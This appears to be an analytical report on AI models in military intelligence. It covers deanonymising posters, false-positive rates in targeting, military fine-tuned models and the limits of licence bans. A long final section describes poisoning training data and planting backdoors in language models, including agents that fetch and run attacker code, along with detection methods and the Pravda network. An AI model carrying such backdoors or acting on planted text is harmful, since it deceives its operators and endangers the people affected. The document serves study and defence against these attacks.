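People who post in public have long been protected, mostly without knowing it, because nobody had time to study them. Anthropic writes that what protects people and facilities from intelligence targeting is often "not secrecy so much as cost". The data was already online or for sale, but a trained analyst had to search it and connect the pieces. Lermen and colleagues call this protection practical obscurity and think it no longer holds. Ko and colleagues describe the need for expertise and manual checking as a barrier that AI agents weaken.

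Measurements suggest that models can read posts faster and at lower cost than people can. Staab and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a model inferred traits 240 times faster than human labellers and at a hundredth of the cost. A typical task in Anthropic's account-linking test contained about 37,000 words, which would take a person two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview produced its full assessment in about 11 minutes.

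At the prices Lermen and colleagues paid, investigating a million accounts would cost between one and four million dollars, which most defence ministries could afford. If a human analyst needed an hour per account, the same work would take about 500 people one year.

Cheaper analysis probably changes more for small groups than for large states. A major intelligence agency already has analysts, intercepts and satellites, and may be limited by other things, such as how many drones it can send to check a location. A militia may have had no analysts, intercepts or satellites. Anthropic expects both kinds of user to benefit, but its tests compare models with each other and do not measure how much better a real analyst or militia member does with a model than without one.

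The tests also leave out most of the consequences of a wrong result. Lermen and colleagues had the correct answers for their Hacker News users, and so did Anthropic for its tweets. An army would still need people to check each result some other way.

### Rare targets and false alarms

The amount of checking needed depends heavily on how rare the targets are. In a hypothetical case, an army is looking for 1,000 enemy fighters among a million accounts. Its software recognises 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 900 fighters and 9,990 other people, so only about one flag in twelve is correct, even though the software classifies about 99% of all accounts correctly.

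In general, if a share *t* of accounts belongs to real targets, and the software catches a share *d* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of flags that are correct is *td* / (*td* + (1 − *t*)*f*). When targets are rare, *f* matters far more than *d*. Catching every fighter would add only 100 correct flags. For half the flags to be correct, *f* would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

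None of these tests measured how often a model mistakes a real civilian for a fighter, so the 1% figure is a guess. Some of them report high precision because their conditions were easier. In Wen and Li's experiment, six setups each got 89 to 97% of their high-confidence answers right, but every interview was based on a real person with a public profile. Where most people have no such profile, a model would have fewer correct answers to find but as many chances to be wrong.

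A model's stated confidence can also be misleading. Without search, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4 Flash made fewer guesses but expressed high confidence in a larger share of them. Of its most confident answers, 55% were correct without search, compared with 99% with search.

Lermen and colleagues did look at rare matches, and their result is more favorable to the attacker. They estimated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method could find about 9% of the matches, with nine in ten of its identifications correct. The evidence for this estimate is thin. To be that accurate, the method could wrongly identify only about one in a million of the accounts without a match, and the researchers tested about 5,000 of them. Even if the method made no errors on those accounts, its true error rate could be six in 10,000, which would mean more than 60 wrong identifications for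 every right one. The researchers warn that such estimates vary a lot when matches are very rare.

A second source of evidence can reduce the errors. If the army in the example checks its 10,890 flags against phone records, and that check also catches 90% of fighters and wrongly flags 1% of others, it is left with 810 fighters and about 100 other people. But this works only if the two checks' errors are independent. A woman who posts about a brigade because her brother serves in it probably also calls him, so both checks may flag her for the same innocent reason.

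The flags would still be useful as leads, since they reduce a million accounts to about 11,000. One analyst would need more than five years to review them at an hour each. At three minutes each, the time the fictional analyst has in the Airwars story, the review would take about 14 weeks. But three minutes may not be enough to find out that a man who posts from the barracks every morning delivers bread there.

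## Military intelligence models in China, the United States and Israel

The models Anthropic tested had not been adapted for military work. Armed forces also want their own models, partly because they can't send secret material to a company's servers and because web text may leave out what they need. They often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Three military models are publicly known in outline.

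| | ChatBIT | Defense Llama | Unit 8200's model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country | China | United States | Israel |
| Base model | Llama-13B | Llama 3 | Unknown |
| Added data | About 100,000 military dialogue records from the internet | Military doctrine, laws of war, Pentagon policies | About 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted calls and texts |
| Intended use | Answering analysts' questions about open-source intelligence | Planning operations and studying adversaries' weaknesses | Answering questions about people under surveillance |
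| Public evidence of quality | Word-overlap scores and a few sample answers | A flawed answer in an advertisement | None |

### ChatBIT

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, described ChatBIT, a language model for military intelligence, in a Chinese defence journal. Two of the six researchers worked at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the others at two civilian universities. The team considered existing language models too prone to hallucination, or making things up, for this work. So they fine-tuned Llama-13B, an early open-weight model from Meta with 13 billion weights, on about 100,000 military dialogue records that they had collected online.

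ChatBIT was built almost entirely from public text. Meta had trained the base model on about a trillion tokens, mostly from the web, and the military records also came from the internet. As far as is known, ChatBIT contained no secret intelligence.

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang, Reuters, 2024) quotes Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, who called the 100,000 records used to train ChatBIT "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what the researchers had achieved. If a record averaged 200 tokens, the set would total 20 million, or 0.002% of Llama's original training text. But fine-tuning normally uses far less data than pretraining, because the model has already learned the language and mainly has to learn how to answer a certain kind of question. Pineau's comparison is a better reason to doubt that ChatBIT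 learned many new military facts than to doubt that it learned how to answer military questions.

Fine-tuning also takes little computing power. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) cites the ChatBIT paper when describing low-rank adaptation, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Many of Llama-13B's weights sit in grids of 5,120 by 5,120, about 26 million numbers each. A researcher can train one grid of 5,120 by 8 and another of 8 by 5,120, multiply them and add the result to the original. The two smaller grids contain about 82,000 numbers, 0.3% as many as the full grid. (Eight is a common choice for the narrow side, though ChatBIT's may have been different.) A university can do this on its own computers without telling Meta.

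Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, another adaptation of Llama-13B, on four measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on each. One measure, BLEU, is based on how many of the answer's short word sequences appear in the reference. The other three, versions of ROUGE, are based mainly on how much of the reference's wording appears in the answer. None of the four measures factual accuracy. If the correct answer is "The battalion moved north of the river on Tuesday", an answer with "south" in place of "north" still matches eight of the nine words.

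Fine-tuning on military questions and answers would tend to raise these scores even if ChatBIT had learned nothing new, because it teaches a model to imitate how such answers are phrased. The scores therefore only weakly support the researchers' claim that ChatBIT is more accurate and reliable.

Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, is more impressed and describes some of the sample answers. When the researchers asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly listed its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna answered incorrectly. But the researchers chose these examples, and an analyst could have found the same information on the laboratory's website.

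ChatBIT was probably less capable than Pomfret and Pang's report suggests. They reported that it outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4, but the 90% was a claim about Vicuna's general performance, and beating Vicuna on word overlap doesn't make a model nearly as capable as GPT-4. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and there is no public evidence that the PLA put it into service. ChatBIT's researchers described strategic planning and command decision-making as uses to explore in future.

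### Chinese military OSINT since ChatBIT

*Artificial Eyes* (Haver 2025), a Recorded Future study of Chinese military articles, patents and purchasing records, found a much wider effort. Many of the proposed uses are ordinary office work. In December 2024, Geng Guotong, who co-wrote the ChatBIT paper, and colleagues applied for a patent on a model that writes Chinese news briefs from English-language websites, much as the American service of 1941 did from the foreign press. Another PLA institute proposed using a language model to turn political and economic news from the internet into datasets of events for strategic analysis.

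Inventors at a research institute of NORINCO, a state-owned arms manufacturer, proposed a more ambitious system. They would adapt ChatGLM, a Chinese open-weight model, with public material, reports from informants, intercepted signals, maps and satellite images, and technical data on weapons. Software would use the public material to map social media connections and identify people who appeared together in the news. Military specialists would check one collection of examples for periodic fine-tuning. The system would update a second collection with the latest intelligence and draw on it when preparing the model's input.

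The second collection addresses a weakness that writers in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, pointed out in August 2024. They compared large models to encyclopaedias that can only answer from their training data, and argued that such models can't replace current intelligence.

Smaller tools may be more practical. *A Method for Named Entity Recognition in Military Intelligence Domain* describes adapting a small general-purpose model to pick out names in open-source military text. Labelled examples are scarce in this field, so the researchers combined fine-tuning with expert knowledge that the model looks up as it runs, and they report that this costs little. Such software could turn posts into a searchable list of units and places, though an analyst would still have to check it.

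Patents and tenders are evidence that someone designed a system or wanted to buy one, but they don't establish that it works. Haver found three likely cases in which the PLA or the defence industry bought or sought generative AI for intelligence. In April 2025, for example, an unnamed buyer wanted a service to collect and translate news and social media posts, with a large model to analyse them, answer questions and write reports. By late May 2025 Haver had also found more than 150 references to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, in military purchasing records. Some were repeat references to the same document, and it is unclear from the records whether the PLA was using DeepSeek for intelligence.

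The clearest claim of delivery comes from the seller itself, the Chinese data company TRS, which has built an OSINT model on top of DeepSeek's. TRS lists "multiple defense departments" and two military universities among its customers, and claims to have collected more than 500 billion pieces of data from 196 countries and regions. The universities may be studying the model more than using it for surveillance. Haver warns that companies selling such tools have an incentive to exaggerate, and concludes that it remains unclear how effective the tools will be.

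The evidence from 2026 still consists mostly of purchasing notices. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, both led by Republicans, published a joint investigation of Chinese models in November. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the committees cite a May request for a system that would run models from four Chinese families, including DeepSeek and Kimi, entirely on an internal military network without internet access. A July notice specified DeepSeek for a training facility where personnel practise cyberattacks. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA used DeepSeek.

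Kimi K3, which came out two months after the request, would suit such a network. It did nearly as well as the best models on some of Anthropic's tests of locating people, and the PLA could use it for that work without the specialised training that ChatBIT needed. However, a model on an isolated network can search only the data that someone has copied to that network.

Some Chinese companies claim they already use public data for targeting. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a social media post by one firm, Jing'an, which said it had tracked more than 100 US warships and dozens of military aircraft in late January and early February by cross-checking ship and flight data. The Iran-linked user's naval handbooks drew on the same sort of data. Jing'an's post was advertising, and it doesn't show how precise or recent the positions were. US officials and former analysts doubted that Chinese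 firms could penetrate American stealth communications, though one official was worried about the intent.

### Defense Llama

Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data and works for the Pentagon, announced Defense Llama in November 2024. The model is a version of Meta's Llama 3 adapted for government users to plan military or intelligence operations or understand an adversary's weaknesses. According to Scale, the added data included military doctrine, international humanitarian law and policies that fit the Pentagon's guidelines.

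Much of that material is public text. Anyone can download the Air Force's targeting doctrine, the *Law of War Manual* and the Geneva Conventions, so Meta may well have trained Llama 3 on them before Scale fine-tuned it. Scale called its dataset "vast" but has not disclosed how much of it came from outside the web.

Scale's website advertised Defense Llama with a question about weaponeering, the choice of a weapon for a particular target. A hypothetical user asked which JDAMs (bombs fitted with a guidance kit) an F-35B could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while minimising collateral damage. The tool suggested three bombs, weighing between 500 and 2,000 pounds.

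Every targeting and munitions specialist who spoke to The Intercept considered the answer useless or nearly useless. Trevor Ball, a former US Army bomb disposal technician, found technical errors, including a 500-pound penetrating bomb that the United States does not have. He also noted that the user's request for a JDAM ruled out the munitions that forces generally use to limit nearby damage. Wes Bryant, the former targeting officer who later criticised the Pentagon's neglect of its no-strike list, objected to the suggestion of a type of 2,000-pound bomb that had killed many civilians in Gaza.

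Defense Llama also answered a question that a competent colleague would have sent back, because nobody can choose a bomb sensibly without knowing what the building is, where it stands and who is nearby. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who runs the consultancy Armament Research Services, thought the answer would be most dangerous for someone without munitions training, who would be less likely to notice the mistakes. The fatal mistake in Minab was misidentifying the building, which good advice on munitions would not have corrected.

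Scale replied that the image was only meant to show that a customised model can respond to military questions, and that it was "ridiculous" to treat it as the output of a deployed product. It then added a caption, "for demo purposes only". The reply is partly reasonable, since a website mock-up isn't a test. But Scale had used the same scenario in a private demonstration for the news site DefenseScoop, so it evidently thought the question showed the tool at its best. DefenseScoop reported that the tool gave a long answer that raised several factors worth considering.

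Scale did not say whether military customers used Defense Llama in this way. Bryant was sure in 2024 that no American targeting team would choose weapons with such a model, and that anyone who suggested it would be "laughed out of the room". Public accounts of Claude's use with Maven in Iran don't describe it choosing weapons, so Bryant may still be right about this task.

### Unit 8200's model

Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, began exploring language models after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and The Guardian from March 2025, reports that OpenAI refused to let the unit run its model on the army's internal, offline system. Existing models also handled only standard Arabic, the language of books and news. The unit needed text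 in the dialects Palestinians speak, but a source told the reporters that transcripts of conversations and WhatsApp chats don't exist online "in the quantity needed to train such a model".

The unit therefore used what it had intercepted. According to one source, it trained its model on 100 billion words of Arabic, some of it from surveillance of Palestinians. By the estimate above, that is about 5,000 times as much text as ChatBIT's military records. The Guardian's report, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, describes large volumes of telephone conversations and text messages. The Jerusalem Post adds that the training covered Lebanese dialects.

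Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, described the effort in a public lecture in 2024. Its goal was to collect "all the data the State of Israel has ever had in Arabic". +972 Magazine doesn't report whether the unit started from an existing open-weight model. If it did, public text may still have supplied the model's standard Arabic and much of its general knowledge.

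An innocent call is as useful as a suspicious one for teaching a model dialect. A security source gave the example of someone phoning to say they are waiting outside a school, which has no intelligence value but is "gold" as training data. Callers could not have kept their words out of the model by posting less online. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the unit was using highly personal information from people not suspected of a crime to train a tool that could later help establish suspicion.

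A model trained on these calls would learn how people in Hebron talk much better than it would retain the fact that two of them had met, so training alone would not make it a reliable source on the callers. Ori Goshen is co-chief executive of AI21 Labs, an Israeli language-model company whose employees worked on the project as reservists. He thinks the main benefit to intelligence agencies is retrieving facts scattered across many sources, so that an officer could ask whether two people had ever met. Software would first have to find the relevant calls, and a model trained on the dialect could then interpret them. Goshen also warned that the answers often make no sense.

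How well the model works is not publicly known. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that it existed, but the unit was still training it in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether it had been deployed. The army declined to answer specific questions but said that professionals oversee any use of technology through a rigorous process to ensure accurate intelligence.

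The Israeli army's smaller language models give some idea of how it might use a larger one. They transcribe calls and translate them into Hebrew, and according to two sources they help to find Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack Israelis. Commanders who know no Arabic can then choose people to arrest. One source said a division commander sometimes simply "wants 100 arrests per month" in his area. Several sources said a vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, a six-month prison term without charge or trial that the army can renew.

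These accounts concern arrests in the West Bank, and the investigation doesn't claim that the new model chooses people to bomb. +972 Magazine had previously reported that a separate program, Lavender, marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that the army bombed many of them although it knew the program was wrong about 10% of the time.

### Llama's ban on military use

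When Reuters reported on ChatBIT on 1 November 2024, Meta's terms for Llama prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". On 4 November, Meta announced that it would allow US government agencies and defence contractors to use Llama for national security.

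Meta had probably been planning the exception for some time, although it looks like a response to ChatBIT. Three days is a short time to reverse such a policy, and Scale had a product ready to announce. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, cites the exception as an example of how hard it is to hold companies responsible for governing military AI.

Meta's ban on military use of Llama seems to have restrained an American contractor more than the Chinese armed forces. Scale announced Defense Llama only once Meta permitted it, presumably because Meta could have sued Scale or stopped doing business with it. Chinese researchers used Llama 2 without waiting for permission. Researchers at AVIC, a state-owned aircraft manufacturer, used it to plan the jamming of enemy radar, and Cheung reports that this raised scores in a simulation by about 25 to 31%. Researchers at a NORINCO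 institute explored using it to control simulated forces in training exercises.

Meta would have to discover a breach before it could enforce the ban against the PLA. ChatBIT became known because its developers published a paper about it. If an army runs a model on an isolated network and publishes nothing, the model's original developer has no traffic to inspect. The House Committee on Homeland Security notes that renaming an adapted model or building it into another product also makes its origin hard to trace.

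Meta would then need a court with power over the user. A Chinese court is unlikely to order the PLA to give up a useful tool, and foreign states are largely immune from lawsuits in American courts. Even if Meta won, it could not check whether the army had deleted every copy. Ending the licence would make further use unlawful, but the weights would still work.

A company that hosts a service is in a much stronger position to enforce its terms. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off Unit 8200's access to some of its technology, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025). Reporters had revealed that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian calls on Microsoft's servers, in breach of the company's terms. Microsoft didn't need to go to court to cut off access, but it acted only after the story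 came out.

A foreign army can make use of a hosted model even when its weights are private, by saving the model's answers and training another model on them, a technique called distillation. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, says that researchers in a PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise sensitive military source code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries, to run entirely inside military networks. Other researchers at a university close to the weapons industry used Claude to generate training data for software that monitors social media, although Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

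In a longer version of the report carried by MyJoyOnline, Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the data company Sapien, says distilled models remain less capable than the models they learn from. Withholding a model's weights can therefore still put a foreign army at a disadvantage, while publishing them under a licence does not.

Cheung calls the restrictions in Llama's licence "paper tigers". That is a fair description of their effect on the PLA, but such terms can influence companies and universities that fear a lawsuit or want to keep working with Meta, and may persuade some engineers not to take part. Against a foreign army, they probably serve mainly to let the developer say truthfully that it did not consent.

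### Licences for newer open-weight models

American licence terms matter less to the PLA than they did in 2024 because good Chinese models are now available. The House Committee on Homeland Security found that the United States has no open-weight model that competes with them on price and performance. At least one major Chinese developer has also dropped its licence restrictions on military use.

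DeepSeek (2023) published an early licence that ruled out certain uses of its models so that the company could act against misuse. Legaltech News (2025) reported that DeepSeek's custom licence barred "any military use". The article applied this ban to the R1 model, which appears to be a mistake because R1 is under the MIT License. That licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute a work as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek moved V3 to the same licence in March 2025, according to *DeepSeek updates V3 AI model, adopts new license* (2025). ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms, found R1's licence unchanged in June 2026.

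PLA and American military units can therefore run R1 without breaching its licence. The old ban might not have made much difference in China anyway, since DeepSeek would be very unlikely to sue its own country's army.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT License with one extra clause, which Willison (2026) quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The clause required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently, but did not restrict military use. The House Committee on Homeland Security reports that newer Chinese licences go further and require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

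These commercial terms are much easier to enforce than a ban on military use. A product with 100 million users is hard to hide, and the company behind it has money and a reputation to lose. An army can use a model in secret and earns no revenue from it.

The files are also easy to move. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Willison gives their size as 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Running a model that large takes a lot of expensive hardware, but a defence ministry can afford it. The House Committee on Homeland Security says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. This could keep future weights from foreign armies, but they could still use any copies of Kimi K3 they had already downloaded.

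## Poisoned web text in training data

Data poisoning means placing text where developers will collect it for training, in order to change how the trained model behaves. ChatBIT and Defense Llama were both built on Meta models trained mostly on web pages, which anyone can publish. An army that adopts a poisoned model inherits the changed behavior, probably without knowing it.

Poisoned text can change a model's behaviour generally, such as by making it describe a government more favourably. It can also create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a word or phrase. Backdoors are harder to notice because the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

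### The cost of altering a dataset

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could get into the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether that was realistic. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. If the owner of a listed site lets its domain name lapse, someone else can buy it and serve different pictures. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of either of two popular datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, for $60. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures. They replaced 1,000 pictures in a private copy, and the model trained on it misclassified an image they had chosen 60% of the time.

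Developers train on periodic copies of Wikipedia, so a false edit can end up in a copy even if editors soon undo it. Researchers estimated, without making any edits themselves, that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles. The share was higher in 22 of 35 other languages and reached about 25% in one. These estimates ignore bans and limits on editing, which would probably stop an attacker from coming close to them.

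Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison them, and found none. After they warned the maintainers of the ten datasets they had studied, six of the datasets were updated with digital fingerprints of the original pictures, which let users discard any that have changed. The $60 price is therefore partly out of date. The fingerprints don't help with ordinary web text, because there is no trusted original to compare it with.

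### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents however large the training set is (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed share of the training text, and even 0.01% of a modern collection is a lot of text. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and repeated each setting three times. They trained 72 models in total, including runs in which the two smaller models got half or double the usual amount of text.

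The team tried to plant a harmless behaviour, in which the model produces gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured success by how unpredictable the text became when the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. With 250, the rise in unpredictability by the end of training was more than four times the team's threshold for success.

A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Each model normally trained on 20 tokens per weight, which gives these shares:

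| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Share that 250 documents make up | Documents needed if the share had to stay at 0.0035% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

About one in 620,000 of the largest model's training tokens was poisoned, compared with one in 29,000 for the smallest, yet the largest model learned the behaviour just as well. This is plausibly because larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which makes up for the dilution. The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the training data in two further experiments. One trained a model to switch from English to German, and the other trained a finished chat model to comply with harmful requests when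 a trigger appeared.

If the same amount of poisoned text worked on the larger Olmo 3 model, which was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, one poisoned token in 13 million would be enough. But 5.5 trillion tokens is 21 times as much text as the largest model in the experiment was trained on, and nobody has published a test at that scale.

Teaching a model to produce gibberish is also very simple. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data, for example. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. More training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, so some of the effect might have faded before any customer used the model.

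### How much planted text reaches a model

The experimenters put their documents straight into the training data, but text posted on the web first has to get past the crawler and the filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely text left in public comment sections was to get through, using the tools that the Allen Institute for AI had published for Olmo 3. They simulated the comments on saved pages and posted nothing on real websites.

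Of about 182,000 crawled pages, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts a page's main text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the filters. At these rates, about 0.13% of pages would carry a planted comment into the training set, so an attacker who tried pages at random would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages in. That is far too many to do by hand but feasible for an automated campaign. The estimate does not account for the sites' own spam controls, which might stop such a campaign.

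The estimate applies to one developer's filters, and others may be stricter. The result also depends on chance and web design. When the researchers repeated the exercise with web advertisements, essentially none of the text got through, because the saved pages didn't contain the wording of the ads.

### Whether planted behaviour survives later training

Two follow-ups from 2026 reached quite different results on persistence. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights to work as agents that run commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to fetch and run a program from an attacker's server. After pretraining on poisoned text, each model was trained on clean data in three further stages.

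The backdoor survived all three. In one version, the trigger was a company's name in the location of a file, which could turn up in ordinary work. The 4-billion-weight agent carried out the attack at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with that trigger, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. An average success rate as low as 8% per attempt could produce the 92.7% figure. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the largest model's rate was 10.5%. Without a trigger, the models almost never attacked, and their scores on standard tests were within a point of an unpoisoned model's.

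The results are much stronger than the gibberish experiment's, but the researchers also used much more poisoned text, roughly 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the training data. When they cut this to 2,500 documents and used the rare trigger, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single run. A complicated behaviour may therefore need far more than 250 documents to work reliably. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, though they couldn't afford to test any. Their work isn't fully independent of the earlier studies, since Nicholas Carlini is an author of all three.

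Graf and colleagues planted an opinion instead of a backdoor, teaching models of up to 1.3 billion weights to prefer one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. At the same 0.1% dose, the largest model chose the favoured company 71.5% of the time after pretraining, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean conversations cut this gap to 2.6 percentage points. The smallest model kept a gap of 7.4 points, so the larger models lost more of the planted preference, the opposite of the other study's result.

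The kind of behaviour that was poisoned probably explains this. Fine-tuning teaches a model how to answer ordinary questions, and a question about which car is better is similar enough that its answer changes too. But clean training data rarely if ever contains a backdoor's trigger, so fine-tuning on it does little to teach the model to stop responding to the trigger. If this is right, an army that fine-tunes a poisoned model on its own documents may correct some slanted opinions but leave a backdoor in place.

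Neither study tested planting a false fact about a place. Getting a model to describe the village clinic as a barracks would fall between what the two studies tested. The false claim has no trigger, but ordinary fine-tuning data would probably not mention the clinic, so the claim might last longer than a preference for Citroën. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

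A buyer could also examine the model itself for backdoors. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) lists the military among the high-stakes users of language models. The researchers built about 800 models with backdoors, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion weights, and tried to recover the triggers as a defender would. They had access to the weights and an idea of what bad behaviour to look for, but not the training data or a clean copy of the model for comparison.

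Three automated search methods never found a trigger. They kept finding other strings that made the model misbehave, of a kind that also works on many clean models. A much simpler method, trying about 24,000 candidate strings one by one to see which caused the behaviour most often, found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates, so they didn't test whether a defender would think of trying it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a defender could try every one-token trigger, but there are 10 billion possible two-token triggers.

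Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably exposes every backdoor. But they found that some poisoned models became unusually easy to talk out of their safety rules in general, and a buyer could treat that as a warning sign. They planted the backdoors through fine-tuning, with poisoned examples making up between 1% and 10% of the data, so a backdoor from pretraining might look different.

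Other tools are in development. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that came close to identifying a backdoor trigger based on the word "deployment". Its top suggestions were similar phrases about deployment, but none set off the backdoor. Such a result would still be useful to a ministry deciding whether to buy a model, since the ministry needs a reason to reject the model more than it needs the exact trigger.

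All of these methods require access to the model's weights, so an army could use them on an open-weight model but usually not on a hosted one. The developer of a hosted model can run the tests itself and also has the training data.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence language models through web text involves Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Russian websites that republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people read the sites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots instead of people. The group called this "LLM grooming".

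In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. According to a copy of the results in the AI Incident Database, the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in the rest.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much less repetition of disinformation. They put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. The researchers attribute these cases to data voids, subjects on which few reliable pages exist. A chatbot that searches the web for an obscure rumour may find only pages that spread it. An article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) describes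 an informal retest of some of NewsGuard's prompts, in which ChatGPT and Copilot called two of the stories false and linked to fact-checkers.

Both audits could be right even if the chatbots they tested were identical. If a chatbot repeated a false story half the time when there was a data void and 2% of the time otherwise, it would fail about 34% of the time when two thirds of an auditor's questions fell into data voids, but about 5% of the time when 6% did. NewsGuard chose stories that the network was known to have spread, which probably favoured obscure ones. Alyukov and colleagues used only 13 prompts and call their study preliminary. Neither percentage is therefore a reliable estimate of how often ordinary users see such claims.

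The explanations are compatible. A propagandist who wants to influence chatbots would benefit from finding and filling data voids, and Lawfare treats accidental exposure and deliberate grooming as two causes of the same kind of failure. The low figures suggest that the network has had little effect, but they don't show what its owners want.

Military users may encounter data voids more often than most people do, because reliable reporting on a place such as a village near the front may be scarce. A site named after the region may still publish every day. About 40 of the network's Russian-language sites have names that refer to regions of Ukraine, according to Axios.

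### Training or live search

Reports on the Pravda network often confuse what a model learned in training with what a chatbot found through a live search. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data in its headline, but it quotes NewsGuard accusing the network of "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data of artificial intelligence chatbots", which refers to data found through search.

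A chatbot's operator can block a website from search results the same day, but can't simply delete its content from the model's weights. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, says that the only fix for harmful training data is to retrain the model from scratch. That is too strong as a general rule. Fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the planted preferences in the experiment with car makers and other companies, although it didn't remove the agents' backdoors.

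DFRLab also found that the Common Crawl archive held only 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The low 2024 count makes it unlikely that training on these pages caused many of the errors NewsGuard found in March 2025. Live search is the simpler explanation, though models could also have learned the stories from developers' own crawls or from other sites. An auditor could check by asking each question once with search on and once with it off.

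The 40,000 pages might matter more for later models. DFRLab cites the gibberish experiment as a warning, and the network has 160 times as many pages as the 250 documents used there. But those documents all trained models to give the same simple response to the same trigger, whereas the network's articles cover thousands of subjects in ordinary prose. The pages are also a tiny part of the archive, equal to about 0.002% of a single month's crawl. Training on them could still have some effect on subjects that little else covers.

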